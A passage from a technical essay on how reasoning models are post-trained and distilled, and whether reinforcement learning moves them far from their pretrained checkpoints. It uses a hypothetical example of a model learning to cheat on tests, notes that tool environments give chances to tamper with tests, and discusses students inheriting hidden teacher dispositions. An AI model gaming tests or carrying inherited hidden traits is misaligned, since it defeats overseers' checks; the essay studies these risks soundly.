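The theorem does not apply to the six distilled models because their teachers, Dev2 and V3, descend from V3-Base, while the students began as Qwen and Llama models. Tang and Yen's result is more relevant because it crosses model families and uses similar data.

Studies have found differences in how distilled models behave, but the causes are unclear. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones. On benign prompts, the distilled models gave stereotyped responses 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the instruction-tuned models, and toxic responses 20.3% of the time, compared with 17.7%. They were also less accurate on questions of ethics but better at protecting private information. Five of the R1 distilled models started from pretrained checkpoints, so the worse results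 may come from a lack of the safety training that instruction-tuned models have had, rather than from the teacher. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) offers better evidence of a teacher's influence. It found that students that learned safety reasoning from different teachers had different levels of safety, and that these differences were not proportional to the models' size or capability.

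R1 itself is more exposed to subliminal learning than the models distilled from it. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on text from Dev2 and V3, which had both started as V3-Base, so the teachers and student shared an initialization, as the theorem requires. Restarting from V3-Base discarded Dev2's weights, but it also put the student at the starting point from which Dev2's traits would transfer most easily.

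The theorem's other conditions do not hold, because Dev2 had been through a cold start and a full reinforcement learning run, and Dev3's fine-tuning took thousands of updates. The theorem still creates some tension for the small-update argument. The less reinforcement learning moved Dev2 from V3-Base, the better the theorem's approximation fits, and the stronger the case that Dev3 inherited part of whatever changed. If Dev2 had moved a long way, the theorem would guarantee little, but the second premise would be false for Dev2.

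No published test shows that R1 inherited an unwanted trait from its teachers, or that Dev2 had one to pass on. If R1 did inherit one, the later steps in DeepSeek's recipe might not have removed it. In Tang and Yen's experiments, steps comparable to V3's rewriting and R1's harmlessness reward at best weakened an inherited disposition without removing it.

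## Later recipes: Qwen3, and specialists merged by distillation

DeepSeek went back to the pretrained checkpoint twice while developing R1. A few months later, Alibaba's Qwen team trained its larger Qwen3 models in consecutive stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. Since then, DeepSeek and several other developers have switched to training a set of specialist models with reinforcement learning and then teaching one final model to imitate them all.

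### Qwen3's larger models

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the two flagship models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, went through four stages of post-training. Each stage continued from the weights that the previous one had produced:

$$\text{base}\xrightarrow{\ \text{SFT}\ }\text{cold start}\xrightarrow{\ \text{RL}\ }\text{reasoner}\xrightarrow{\ \text{SFT}\ }\text{two-mode model}\xrightarrow{\ \text{RL}\ }\text{Qwen3}$$

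This is the pattern that Wang and colleagues' survey mistakenly attributed to R1.

For the cold start, Qwen collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science that had verified answers or tests. It used an older assistant, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to remove problems that were hard to check or that the assistant could solve without long reasoning. QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model itself trained with reinforcement learning, then generated several solutions to each remaining problem. Qwen threw out solutions that were wrong or repetitive, mixed languages, looked like guesses, or had summaries that didn't match their reasoning. It kept the stage short to teach basic reasoning patterns without limiting what the model could learn later through reinforcement learning. By contrast, the *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes scaling the cold start of a small model from half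 a million examples to 35 million.

The first reinforcement learning stage used GRPO and only 3,995 problems. Over 170 steps, the AIME 2024 score of Qwen3-235B-A22B rose from 70.1 to 85.1. The smallest average KL divergence consistent with that rise, calculated in the same way as for R1-Zero, is 0.06 nats per response, compared with 0.96 for R1-Zero. Qwen3 started well above R1-Zero's initial score of 15.6, at least partly because it had already learned to imitate QwQ-32B. The figure for Qwen3 therefore leaves out some of the movement that reinforcement learning caused in R1-Zero, because SFT had already produced it in Qwen3 before this stage.

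In the third stage, Qwen taught the model to answer either with long reasoning or without it. Qwen fine-tuned the reinforcement-learned model, whereas DeepSeek had restarted from V3-Base at the equivalent point. To keep the extra fine-tuning from damaging the model's reasoning, Qwen used the model's own answers to the cold-start problems as reasoning examples, selecting them by rejection sampling. An unintended habit from the second stage could therefore persist both in the weights and in the training text. After the third stage, the model could also give a sensible answer when its reasoning was cut off partway, although Qwen had not trained it to do this.

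The last stage applied reinforcement learning to more than 20 kinds of task, including tool use over several turns with feedback from real environments. Some rewards came from fixed rules, some from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct comparing answers with a reference solution, and some from a network trained on human preferences. Qwen gives no KL coefficient and names no reference model for either reinforcement learning stage. If the last stage used the usual KL penalty against its own starting point, the reference model was already three training stages away from the pretrained checkpoint.

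### On-policy distillation, step by step

Qwen trained its six smaller models by distillation rather than through the four stages. Each learned first from text written by larger models and then by on-policy distillation, with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher. This took a tenth of the GPU hours and gave better results, both on the first attempt and within 64 attempts. One of the six, Qwen3-14B, is the fixed reference in Pu and colleagues' CANOPY.

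On-policy distillation repeats three steps:

1. The student receives a prompt and generates a response, as in reinforcement learning.
2. The teacher processes that response and, at each position, computes how likely it would have been to produce each possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at those positions towards the teacher's.

For a response y sampled from the student, the quantity to minimise is

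$$\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where π_T is the teacher and y_{<t} is the response up to position t.

Suppose that at one position the student gives three candidate words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The divergence is 0.52 nats. A method that needs less compute uses only the word the student sampled, with ln(π_T/π_θ) as the advantage. That is +0.59 for the first word, −1.79 for the second and −1.39 for the third. The average over the student's choices is −0.52, the negative of the divergence, but a single sample can be far from that average.

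The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes Xiaomi's use of the single-token method, which takes less computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that single-token estimates are noisy and often make training unstable, so DeepSeek compares the whole vocabulary instead. The full comparison also teaches the student about tokens it did not choose. In the experiments with hidden triggers described earlier, students inherited more of a teacher's odd behavior from its token probabilities than from its text, so a method that copies the teacher's skills more faithfully may also copy more of its faults.

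A student learns only in situations that its own responses lead to, so if it never starts on some course of action, it gets no training on how the teacher would have continued. Xiaomi's newer recipe, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), partly removes this limit by having the student take over partway through a trajectory that the teacher began. Each decision point in the trajectory is a possible place to take over.

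On-policy distillation weakens Byrnes and Ord's argument from information. A pass-or-fail reward yields at most one bit per attempt, but a teacher gives feedback on every token, which is why the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) calls the method far more sample-efficient than learning from outcomes. The one-bit limit still applies to what the teacher learned from its own rewards, but not to how quickly a student can copy the result or how many such teachers a developer can combine.

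### A penalty that pulls toward the teacher

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the KL penalty holds a model near its reference while the reward pulls it away. In on-policy distillation the divergence from the teacher is itself the thing to minimise, and for Solar Open 2 it is the entire objective. The pretrained checkpoint does not appear in it. For any pretrained checkpoint π₀,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

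Minimising the left side is therefore the same as reinforcement learning with a penalty, weighted by β = 1, for moving away from π₀. The reward for each response is the log of the teacher's probability for it divided by π₀'s. If reinforcement learning turned π₀ into the teacher, the student is rewarded for responses that reinforcement learning made more likely. The identity holds with any other model in place of π₀, so it does not show that distillation keeps a model near its pretrained checkpoint.

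In the earlier cheating example, suppose the student starts out cheating 1% of the time, like the pretrained checkpoint, and the teacher cheats 50% of the time after reinforcement learning. The logged divergence from the teacher starts at 0.637 nats and falls to zero as training succeeds, while the divergence from the pretrained checkpoint rises from zero to 1.61 nats. An engineer could misread the falling curve as a sign that the student has drifted little from the checkpoint.

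Some recipes separate the two terms. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes training a student on the log-probability difference between each specialist and the model the specialist started from, plus a KL penalty toward a reference model. In principle, that penalty could keep a merged model close to its pretrained checkpoint, but only if the checkpoint is the reference and the penalty is strong.

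### Specialists in place of a chain

Training on one objective after another tends to undo earlier gains, which Xiaomi calls a see-saw effect. *GLM-5* (2026) finds that its sequence of reinforcement learning stages could cause "cumulative degradation" of skills the model already had, and adds a final stage to repair it. The last checkpoints of the earlier SFT and reinforcement learning stages become teachers, each on prompts from its own training set, and the model relearns what it had lost by on-policy distillation. This pulls the model back toward earlier checkpoints, but those checkpoints were already post-trained.

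The need for such repairs is some evidence against the second premise of the small-update argument, at least for a series of stages. If every stage barely changed the model, there should be little to recover. The evidence is indirect because benchmark scores may be easier to disrupt than dispositions.

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek trained the skills in parallel. It started from one pretrained checkpoint and used a large reinforcement learning run to train each specialist. The specialists covered mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, agentic coding, agentic search and other agent tasks. They then generated fine-tuning data for the final model. The fine-tuned model scored only slightly below the specialists, and thousands of steps of further reinforcement learning eliminated the difference. DeepSeek ran this last stage on reasoning, agent and preference tasks together, to avoid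 the forgetting that comes from training on them in turn. Post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining.

V3.2 also trained in over 1,800 environments where it could use tools, so, unlike R1-Zero, it may have had chances to tamper with tests.

DeepSeek kept GRPO's KL penalty for V3.2 but corrected the estimator. The old version put unbounded weight on tokens that the current model considered far less likely than the reference did, so it was noisiest where the two models had diverged. DeepSeek gives no value for the penalty's coefficient, β, but found that different subjects needed different strengths and that mathematics could do better with a weak penalty or none.

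For V4, DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation. Each specialist goes through SFT and then GRPO, and more than ten of them teach a single student, which minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}),$$

where E_i is the i-th specialist and w_i its weight. On tasks that no program can check, the model in training also judges responses against a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. The standard behind the reward can then drift with the model, much as a moving reference does.

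Xiaomi has published the clearest before-and-after figures. In MiMo-V2-Flash, distillation raised the student's score on AIME 2025 from 89.3 to 94.1, just above its best teacher's 93.9. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the student's score rose from 67.8 to 73.4, compared with the teacher's 74.2. So the student gained nearly everything that separate reinforcement learning runs had given those teachers. It could exceed them partly because Xiaomi by default adds an ordinary outcome reward to the teacher's signal.

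In some subjects, the best teacher Xiaomi had for V2-Flash was the student itself before distillation. The student's scores in those subjects still changed, by +4.1 points on a set of hard chat prompts and −3.9 on creative writing. The survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the frozen copy of the student in the next version, MiMo-V2.5, as an "anti-drift anchor". Such an anchor evidently did not prevent all drift in V2-Flash, and it keeps the model close to a checkpoint taken after SFT.

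NVIDIA made a similar change. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes three successive reinforcement learning stages, for many verifiable tasks, for software engineering and for human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes its successor, which goes through SFT, reinforcement learning and a distillation warm-up, then several rounds of distillation from specialists. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA reports that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined. In the second of its two distillation stages, NVIDIA softened the target so that a token to which the teacher assigns very low probability gets an advantage no lower than about −0.22. NVIDIA did not use this kind of distillation for the smaller Lightning model.

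### What the developers disclose

In the table, "n.d." marks a detail that the developer does not disclose in its description of these stages.

| Recipe | Starting checkpoint of each stage | Source of training data | Reference model | KL coefficient | Intermediate checkpoints released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, larger models | Base, then the result of each previous stage | QwQ-32B's solutions; later the model's own solutions and curated examples | n.d. | n.d. | n.d. |
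| Qwen3, smaller models | Base, then the result of fine-tuning on teachers' text | Text from larger models, then the student's own responses | Larger Qwen3 model as teacher | None separate from the distillation loss | n.d. |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Specialists: base. Final model: n.d. for SFT, then the SFT result | Text from the specialists | n.d. | n.d.; varies by subject | n.d. |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Specialists: SFT, then RL. Merged student: n.d. | The student's own responses | More than ten specialists as teachers | n.d. for the specialists | n.d. |
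| MiMo-V2-Flash | Base for SFT; SFT checkpoint for the specialists and apparently for the student | Text from in-house specialists, then the student's own responses | Specialists, or the student itself, as teachers | n.d. for the specialists | n.d. |
| GLM-5 | The result of each previous stage | Final stage: the student's own responses | None in RL; earlier checkpoints as final teachers | Penalty removed | n.d. |
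| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Base for SFT, then the result of each previous stage | Distillation: the student's own responses | Specialists as teachers | n.d. | n.d. |

Lambert describes Kimi's recipes as having neither a penalty nor a reference model. When developers do use a penalty, they usually don't name the reference, so it is hard to say what the penalty measures. Outsiders also can't separate the effect of the specialists' reinforcement learning from that of the merge without the specialists' weights.

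### Branching ancestry

R1's weights had a simple history of two updates, even though its data lineage was longer. A merged model has a separate history for each teacher:

$$\text{base}\xrightarrow{\ \text{SFT}\ }S_i\xrightarrow{\ \text{RL}\ }E_i\quad(i=1,\dots,N),\qquad \text{student}\xrightarrow{\ E_1,\dots,E_N\ }\text{merged model}$$

DeepSeek-V4 has at least 11 teachers, each trained in two stages, which gives at least 22 stage distances before the merge. These distances don't form a single sequence. The mathematics and coding specialists, for example, are separate branches, and a developer would measure their drift on different prompts. Adding up all the distances would therefore be even less meaningful than adding up those from the stages of a single run.

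Suppose reinforcement learning raises the coding specialist's rate of cheating from 1% to 50% and leaves the writing specialist's at 1%. If the developer assigns each prompt to one teacher, as Solar Open 2's developers do with their twelve teachers, a student that copies both specialists perfectly has moved 1.61 nats from the pretrained checkpoint on coding tasks and not at all on writing. The average over an even mixture of prompts is 0.81 nats, which is wrong for both kinds of task. If both teachers instead scored every prompt with equal weight, the formula in *DeepSeek-V4* would give the geometric mean of their odds of cheating, and the student would cheat about 9% of the time. How much of a specialist's disposition the student keeps therefore depends on how prompts are assigned to teachers as well as on the specialist.

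Neither calculation covers a prompt that resembles no teacher's domain, or one that belongs to several. In MiMo-V2-Flash, safety is a domain with its own reinforcement learning, separate from coding and tool use. None of the stage distances could show whether the merged model applies what it learned from a safety teacher while working as an agent, because that depends on how the training generalises.

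A student's initial weights can also come from several models. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), the student starts from the merged parameters of the specialists. Some of those specialists had SFT only in their own field, while others started from a model fine-tuned on many fields. Teachers more often branch from one shared SFT checkpoint, and if the student starts there too, subliminal learning is more likely.

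Even DeepSeek's earlier models contributed to each other's training. V3 helped make R1's training data, but DeepSeek had already fine-tuned V3 partly on reasoning from a model in the R1 series, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

### Releases that build on earlier releases

DeepSeek says it started V3.2 from the *base* checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, not from the finished assistant. It trained that checkpoint on about 946 billion more tokens to add a new attention mechanism before post-training began. V3.2 therefore doesn't belong to a chain in which each release starts from the previous post-trained model and never returns to a pretrained checkpoint. DeepSeek's documentation for V3.2 (2026) lists "N/A" under model dependencies.

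Post-trained models more often influence later releases as teachers. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes distilling a model for text, images and sound from the finished Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. Meta trained a small agent model with both reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which the larger Muse Spark scored the small model's own responses. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning worked better when it followed this distillation than when it followed SFT directly. A student can even learn from models without copying them directly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B learned from the change that one reinforcement learning run had made to the smallest R1 distilled model, and then from the change that another run had made to a Nemotron model.

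Xiaomi's recipe comes closest to starting from a post-trained model. Xiaomi notes that a distilled student can go back into specialist reinforcement learning to produce stronger teachers, then learn from them. If each generation of specialists used the latest student as its reference, trained to convergence with the same reward and β, and passed on everything it learned to the next student, n generations would give the same result as resetting the reference n times in one run. Xiaomi says its method allows this cycle but reports no results from running it, though specialist checkpoints had already generated the SFT data from which MiMo-V2-Flash began.

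## Pretrained checkpoints that already contain reasoning data

The small-update argument depends on the starting model having learned its dispositions from human text. But a recent pretrained checkpoint may have learned partly from models that reinforcement learning had already changed, because developers now pretrain on web text that contains a good deal of chatbot output, and many deliberately add reasoning traces from other models during mid-training.

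### V3-Base's web pages

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained V3-Base only on plain web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic data, even in the last phase of pretraining. But some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base may have indirectly acquired knowledge from those models. DeepSeek does not say how many of the 14.8 trillion tokens came from these answers.

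OpenAI trained its assistants with RLHF, so their answers in V3-Base's training data were already shaped by reinforcement learning. Their influence on V3-Base may well be small, since they were scattered through a huge corpus. DeepSeek also says the mathematics and code in the corpus exposed V3-Base to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". People presumably wrote much of that data, but DeepSeek doesn't separate the human-written part from the rest.

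### Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six pretrained models 500 questions from the MATH training set. With the prompt template that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, V3-Base already produced a fair number of self-reflections, using words such as "aha" and "wait". One answer included "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero's "aha moment" therefore did not come entirely from reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base, but its reflections were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

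This result is slightly at odds with DeepSeek's own count, in which "wait" was almost absent early in R1-Zero's training. The two may be compatible, because Liu and colleagues used different questions and also counted other forms of reflection.

Without a template, V3-Base was the least likely of the six models to answer a question instead of continuing the text, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template, and they did better that way. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks with no template, 23.8% with four worked examples in the prompt, and 0.0% with the R1-Zero template. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the pretrained ancestor of NVIDIA's ProRL model, averaged 33.1% with no template and 19.7% with worked examples.

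Qwen's developers used question-and-answer pairs from chat data in pretraining. Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers joined each question to its answer as continuous text, which would make these "base" models resemble models that had already been through SFT. This remains a hypothesis because the data is undisclosed, but the benchmark scores are consistent with it.

The scores also show that a baseline must specify a prompt as well as a checkpoint. If a developer starts reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the R1-Zero template, much of the early gain would only restore ability that the unsuitable template had suppressed. But because accuracy starts at zero, nearly all of the model's final ability appears to come from the reward.

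Longer responses can also mislead, because some of the growth in length that developers attribute to better reasoning may be a side effect of how the loss is calculated. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO, as commonly implemented, divides each response's loss by its length, so it penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones.

### Two tokens that recover much of the gain

In October 2026, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, reported that fixing the first two tokens of a pretrained model's response can improve its accuracy about as much as reinforcement learning does. They found the tokens without using any correct answers:

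1. They listed the 20 openings, of at most two tokens, that the model was most likely to produce on 30 MATH problems.
2. They sampled 16 continuations of each opening for each problem.
3. They chose the opening whose continuations agreed most often on the final answer.

For Olmo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the chosen cue was a period and a blank line followed by "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, it was "Alright,". The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded. Its last column shows results for versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained checkpoint, as R1-Zero was.

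| Model and benchmark | No cue | With cue | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, AMC 23 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |

With each of ten random openings, Olmo-3-7B scored between 27% and 47% on MATH-500, so the effect depends on which tokens come first. The cue matches reinforcement learning on most rows but falls well short for Olmo on AIME, the hardest of the three benchmarks, where reinforcement learning probably added something more.

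Reinforcement learning also made the cues more likely. In 300-step GRPO runs with no KL penalty, the probability of the cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen. These changes alone imply divergences of at least 0.68 and 1.20 nats per response. The divergence per token was highest at the first two positions and small afterwards, but the small divergences could still add up over a long response.

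More direct evidence comes from an experiment with mixed responses, in which nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from how the response began. The base Olmo model scored 77.7% when it continued an opening written by the reinforcement-learned model, slightly above that model's own 75.1%. The reinforcement-learned model scored 43.7% when it continued an opening by the base model.

Reinforcement learning raised Olmo's perplexity on web text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by 0.41%. This is good evidence for the second premise of the small-update argument if "small" refers to the model's predictions of ordinary text. But a small change in those predictions is poor evidence that the model's behavior is stable. When Wang and colleagues edited one weight matrix to make the base model produce the cue by itself, its mathematics scores rose nearly as much as with the cue supplied,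 while perplexity rose by 0.04%.

The opening of a response also affects safety. When base Olmo-3-7B began directly with "Okay,", it gave harmful responses to 42.4% of unsafe requests. When "Okay" followed a period and a blank line, it did so for 0.2%, and it often reasoned about the request before refusing. So a base model can behave very differently depending on a few tokens, and reinforcement learning might change which behavior usually appears without moving the model far.

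The cue results may not extend to every model. Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B, and they warn that training in several stages may add abilities that a cue cannot bring out. They also suspect that cues are especially effective in models such as Olmo, whose training data repeatedly pairs the same openings with reasoning.

### Mid-training in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a good case for examining that data, because the Allen Institute released its training data and every intermediate checkpoint. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe three stages of base model training:

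1. Pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar sources.
2. Mid-training on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering.
3. Training on another 50 billion tokens (for the 7-billion-parameter model) or 100 billion (for the 32-billion one), which combine long documents with mid-training data.

The mid-training mix includes instruction data and thinking traces to prepare the model for post-training. The developers also compared candidate mixes partly by how well the resulting models responded to post-training. This fits Millidge's remark that mid-training is meant to reduce how far reinforcement learning has to move the model.

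In this mix, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces open with "Okay", which helps explain why the word works as a cue. Wang and colleagues counted 148,607 traces in a 10-billion-token version of the mix and suggest that traces make up roughly 10% of its tokens. At that share, the full mix would hold about 10 billion tokens of reasoning traces. That is more than twice the 4.3 billion tokens DeepSeek used to turn V3-Base into Dev3, but only about 0.2% of Olmo 3's training tokens.

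The reasoning traces in Olmo 3's base training data include output from Gemini, Llama Nemotron and QwQ. QwQ is a reinforcement-trained model that also generated data for Qwen3's cold start. Under Byrnes's rule, training a model to imitate a reinforcement-trained model's output counts as reinforcement learning, so part of Olmo 3's base training does too.

Another model family was also trained on the same data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training three variants of a model on Olmo 3's public mix, two of them with extra data, and then averaging their weights.

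Whether all this counts as pretraining depends partly on the definition. Ettinger and colleagues release the model that results from all three stages as Olmo 3 Base, while *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying training data, places mid-training between pretraining and post-training. An auditor who measures drift "from the end of pretraining" could therefore mean either of two checkpoints.

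### Changing the reasoning data

Because the data is public, Wang and colleagues could change it and train the model again. They took Olmo-3-7B from the end of ordinary pretraining and mid-trained it on 10 billion tokens in which "chicken" replaced every "okay". When they started its responses with "Chicken", the model solved 37.2% of MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. A typical response began "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression". With the full 100 billion tokens, accuracy after "Chicken" was 76.9% with the edit and 18.2% without it.

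They then put "Okay," in front of short questions in the edited mix, in place of the label "Question:". Accuracy after "Okay" fell to 0.2% because the model now tended to produce an unrelated question. Mid-training data can therefore create or destroy a cue. In Olmo's original training, however, "Okay" already improved accuracy at the end of ordinary pretraining, and the advantage grew during mid-training.

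Very little reasoning data affected SmolLM3-3B, another open model. Reasoning traces made up 0.55% of a 2-billion-token mix, or about 11 million tokens. Changing "Okay," to "Chicken," in 1,495 places across 1.7 million documents raised accuracy after "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%. When Wang and colleagues increased the share of traces to 10% in a separate comparison, accuracy rose from 5.4% to 9.5% without a cue and from 19.3% to 25.1% after "Okay".

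They did not follow these SmolLM3 runs with reinforcement learning, so the runs do not show how reasoning data changes what reinforcement learning adds. Work on Llama models is more relevant. Liu and colleagues found that extra mathematics pretraining raised the level that Llama-3.2-3B could reach through reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues cite *OctoThinker* (2025) for a similar result, as well as controlled experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning amplified output patterns that pretraining had favored.

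Together, these results suggest that reasoning data can enable reinforcement learning as well as substitute for it. If a model almost never succeeds, some reasoning data can make successes frequent enough for reinforcement learning to change the model a great deal. Once successes are common, adding more reasoning data reduces how much reinforcement learning changes the model.

### How reasoning data affects the argument

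For models that already reason fairly often, mid-training makes the later drift look smaller. For example, a model might begin 0.1% of its responses with explicit deliberation before mid-training, 14% after it and 65% after reinforcement learning. The first rate is invented, and the other two are those of Olmo-3-7B's cue. The divergence is 0.56 nats across mid-training and 0.68 across reinforcement learning, but 3.84 from the checkpoint before mid-training to the final model. An auditor who looks only at reinforcement learning would report less than a fifth of that total.

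The same data weakens the first premise. If a final model is close to Olmo 3 Base, it is close to a model that learned partly from the reasoning of other AI systems, some of which were trained on rewards. Its similarity to the base model is then weaker evidence that it is close to human text. So mid-training can make the second premise easier to satisfy but less useful for the conclusion.

It is unclear how much this matters for dispositions. Reasoning traces are a tiny fraction of Olmo's data, and people wrote most of the rest. But the SmolLM3 experiment shows that a few million tokens late in training can redirect a behavior, and Tang and Yen found that a student trained on a teacher's correct answers can acquire the teacher's willingness to accept harm, even if the two models come from different families. Nobody has shown that Olmo 3 Base acquired such a trait from QwQ or Gemini, but the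 argument can't rest on the assumption that it didn't.

### Three baselines for the pretrained model

The checkpoint after mid-training is the right baseline for measuring what reinforcement learning changed, at least in a run like R1-Zero's that starts there. Developers usually release this checkpoint as the base model, although Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen3-32B has no released base model.

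Measuring from the checkpoint before mid-training includes the effect of deliberately added reasoning data in the measured change. This is easy for Olmo 3, because that checkpoint is public. It would probably matter less for V3-Base, since DeepSeek says it used only naturally occurring text in the last phase. But the earlier checkpoint was not trained only on human writing either. Wang and colleagues found documents in both Olmo's pretraining and mid-training data with paragraphs that open with phrases such as "As an AI", which is a fairly good sign of chatbot output.

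Only a model trained on text from before chatbots became common, say before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, would closely match the first premise. But the final model would not be descended from it, so comparing the two would also measure differences in architecture, data and ability. Much of the divergence on mathematics problems might arise only because the older text contained fewer worked solutions.

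A fairer test would train two models on corpora matched for subject and quality, differing only in whether they include chatbot-era text, and then give both models the same reinforcement learning. The main pretraining run for the larger Olmo 3 model took about 977,000 GPU hours, or roughly $2 million at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, so the second model would be expensive, but a large developer could afford it. Until someone trains such a pair, the best available stand-in for a model of human text is the checkpoint before mid-training, where the developer has released it.

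## Experiments that measure distance from the starting checkpoint

Several research groups have measured how far reinforcement learning moves a model's output probabilities, weights or internal circuits. Most found that it moves the model less than SFT does. This finding is the best quantitative support for the second premise of the small-update argument. But many of the experiments started from a model that its developer had already post-trained, and several papers call such a model the base.

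### Forgetting and KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues studied why a model that learns a new task by reinforcement learning forgets less of what it could do before than one that learns the task by SFT. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and used three separate tasks: mathematics problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by SFT and some by GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. The GRPO runs lasted one epoch. The researchers then tested old skills on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

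As accuracy on the new task rose, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their old scores, while those of the SFT models fell, most steeply after training on mathematics. Reinforcement learning also did better in a similar comparison on OpenVLA-7B, a model that controls a robot arm. Larger SFT models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off on the chemistry task.

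The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

For the language models, a quadratic function of this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). The paper's higher figure, R² = 0.96, comes from a toy experiment.

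Shenfeld and colleagues first trained their toy model, a three-layer network, on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. They then trained it further on digits alone, counting any digit of the right parity as correct. For a picture of a 4, for example, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. Many different policies could therefore score 100%. Reinforcement learning rewarded every correct answer equally, while SFT trained the model to give arbitrarily chosen correct answers, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

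Results from the two methods fell on a single curve, so a given divergence went with the same amount of forgetting whichever method produced it. KL in the opposite direction fit almost as well (R² = 0.93), and total variation reached 0.80. Measures of weight change reached only 0.34 to 0.58.

Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels were closest to the starting model's own answers. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When they ran SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning, the student showed the same trade-off as its teacher. Forgetting therefore depends on the distribution that training leads to, and SFT can reach one close to the starting model if its examples come from close to that model.

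The forgetting result is weaker evidence about new behavior than about old behavior, because this KL divergence puts the starting model first and so gives little weight to anything that model almost never did. In the cheating example, a rise from 1% to 50% is 0.64 nats in this direction and 1.61 in the other. A rise from 1 in 10²⁰ to 50% would be 0.69 and 22.3. On this measure, a model that adopts a completely new plan half the time would hardly differ from one that adopts, equally often, a plan it already followed now and then.

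Training a small assistant for one epoch is also a short run. R1-Zero had lost 12 points on IF-Eval, one of the six benchmarks Shenfeld and colleagues used to test old skills, after a far longer run. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether their result holds at the scale of frontier models.

### The closest solution may still be far away

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that might explain the smaller movement. It trains on the model's own responses, and it lowers the probability of bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task, using two more methods. One trained the model only on its own correct answers, with new answers sampled throughout training, and behaved much like GRPO. The other used both good and bad examples from outside sources, and behaved like SFT. So the smaller movement comes from training on the model's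 own samples, which is called on-policy training.

A theorem in the paper explains why. Let S be the set of correct responses, and suppose the current model produces one with probability π(S). For any distribution q that contains only correct responses,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\ln \pi(S).$$

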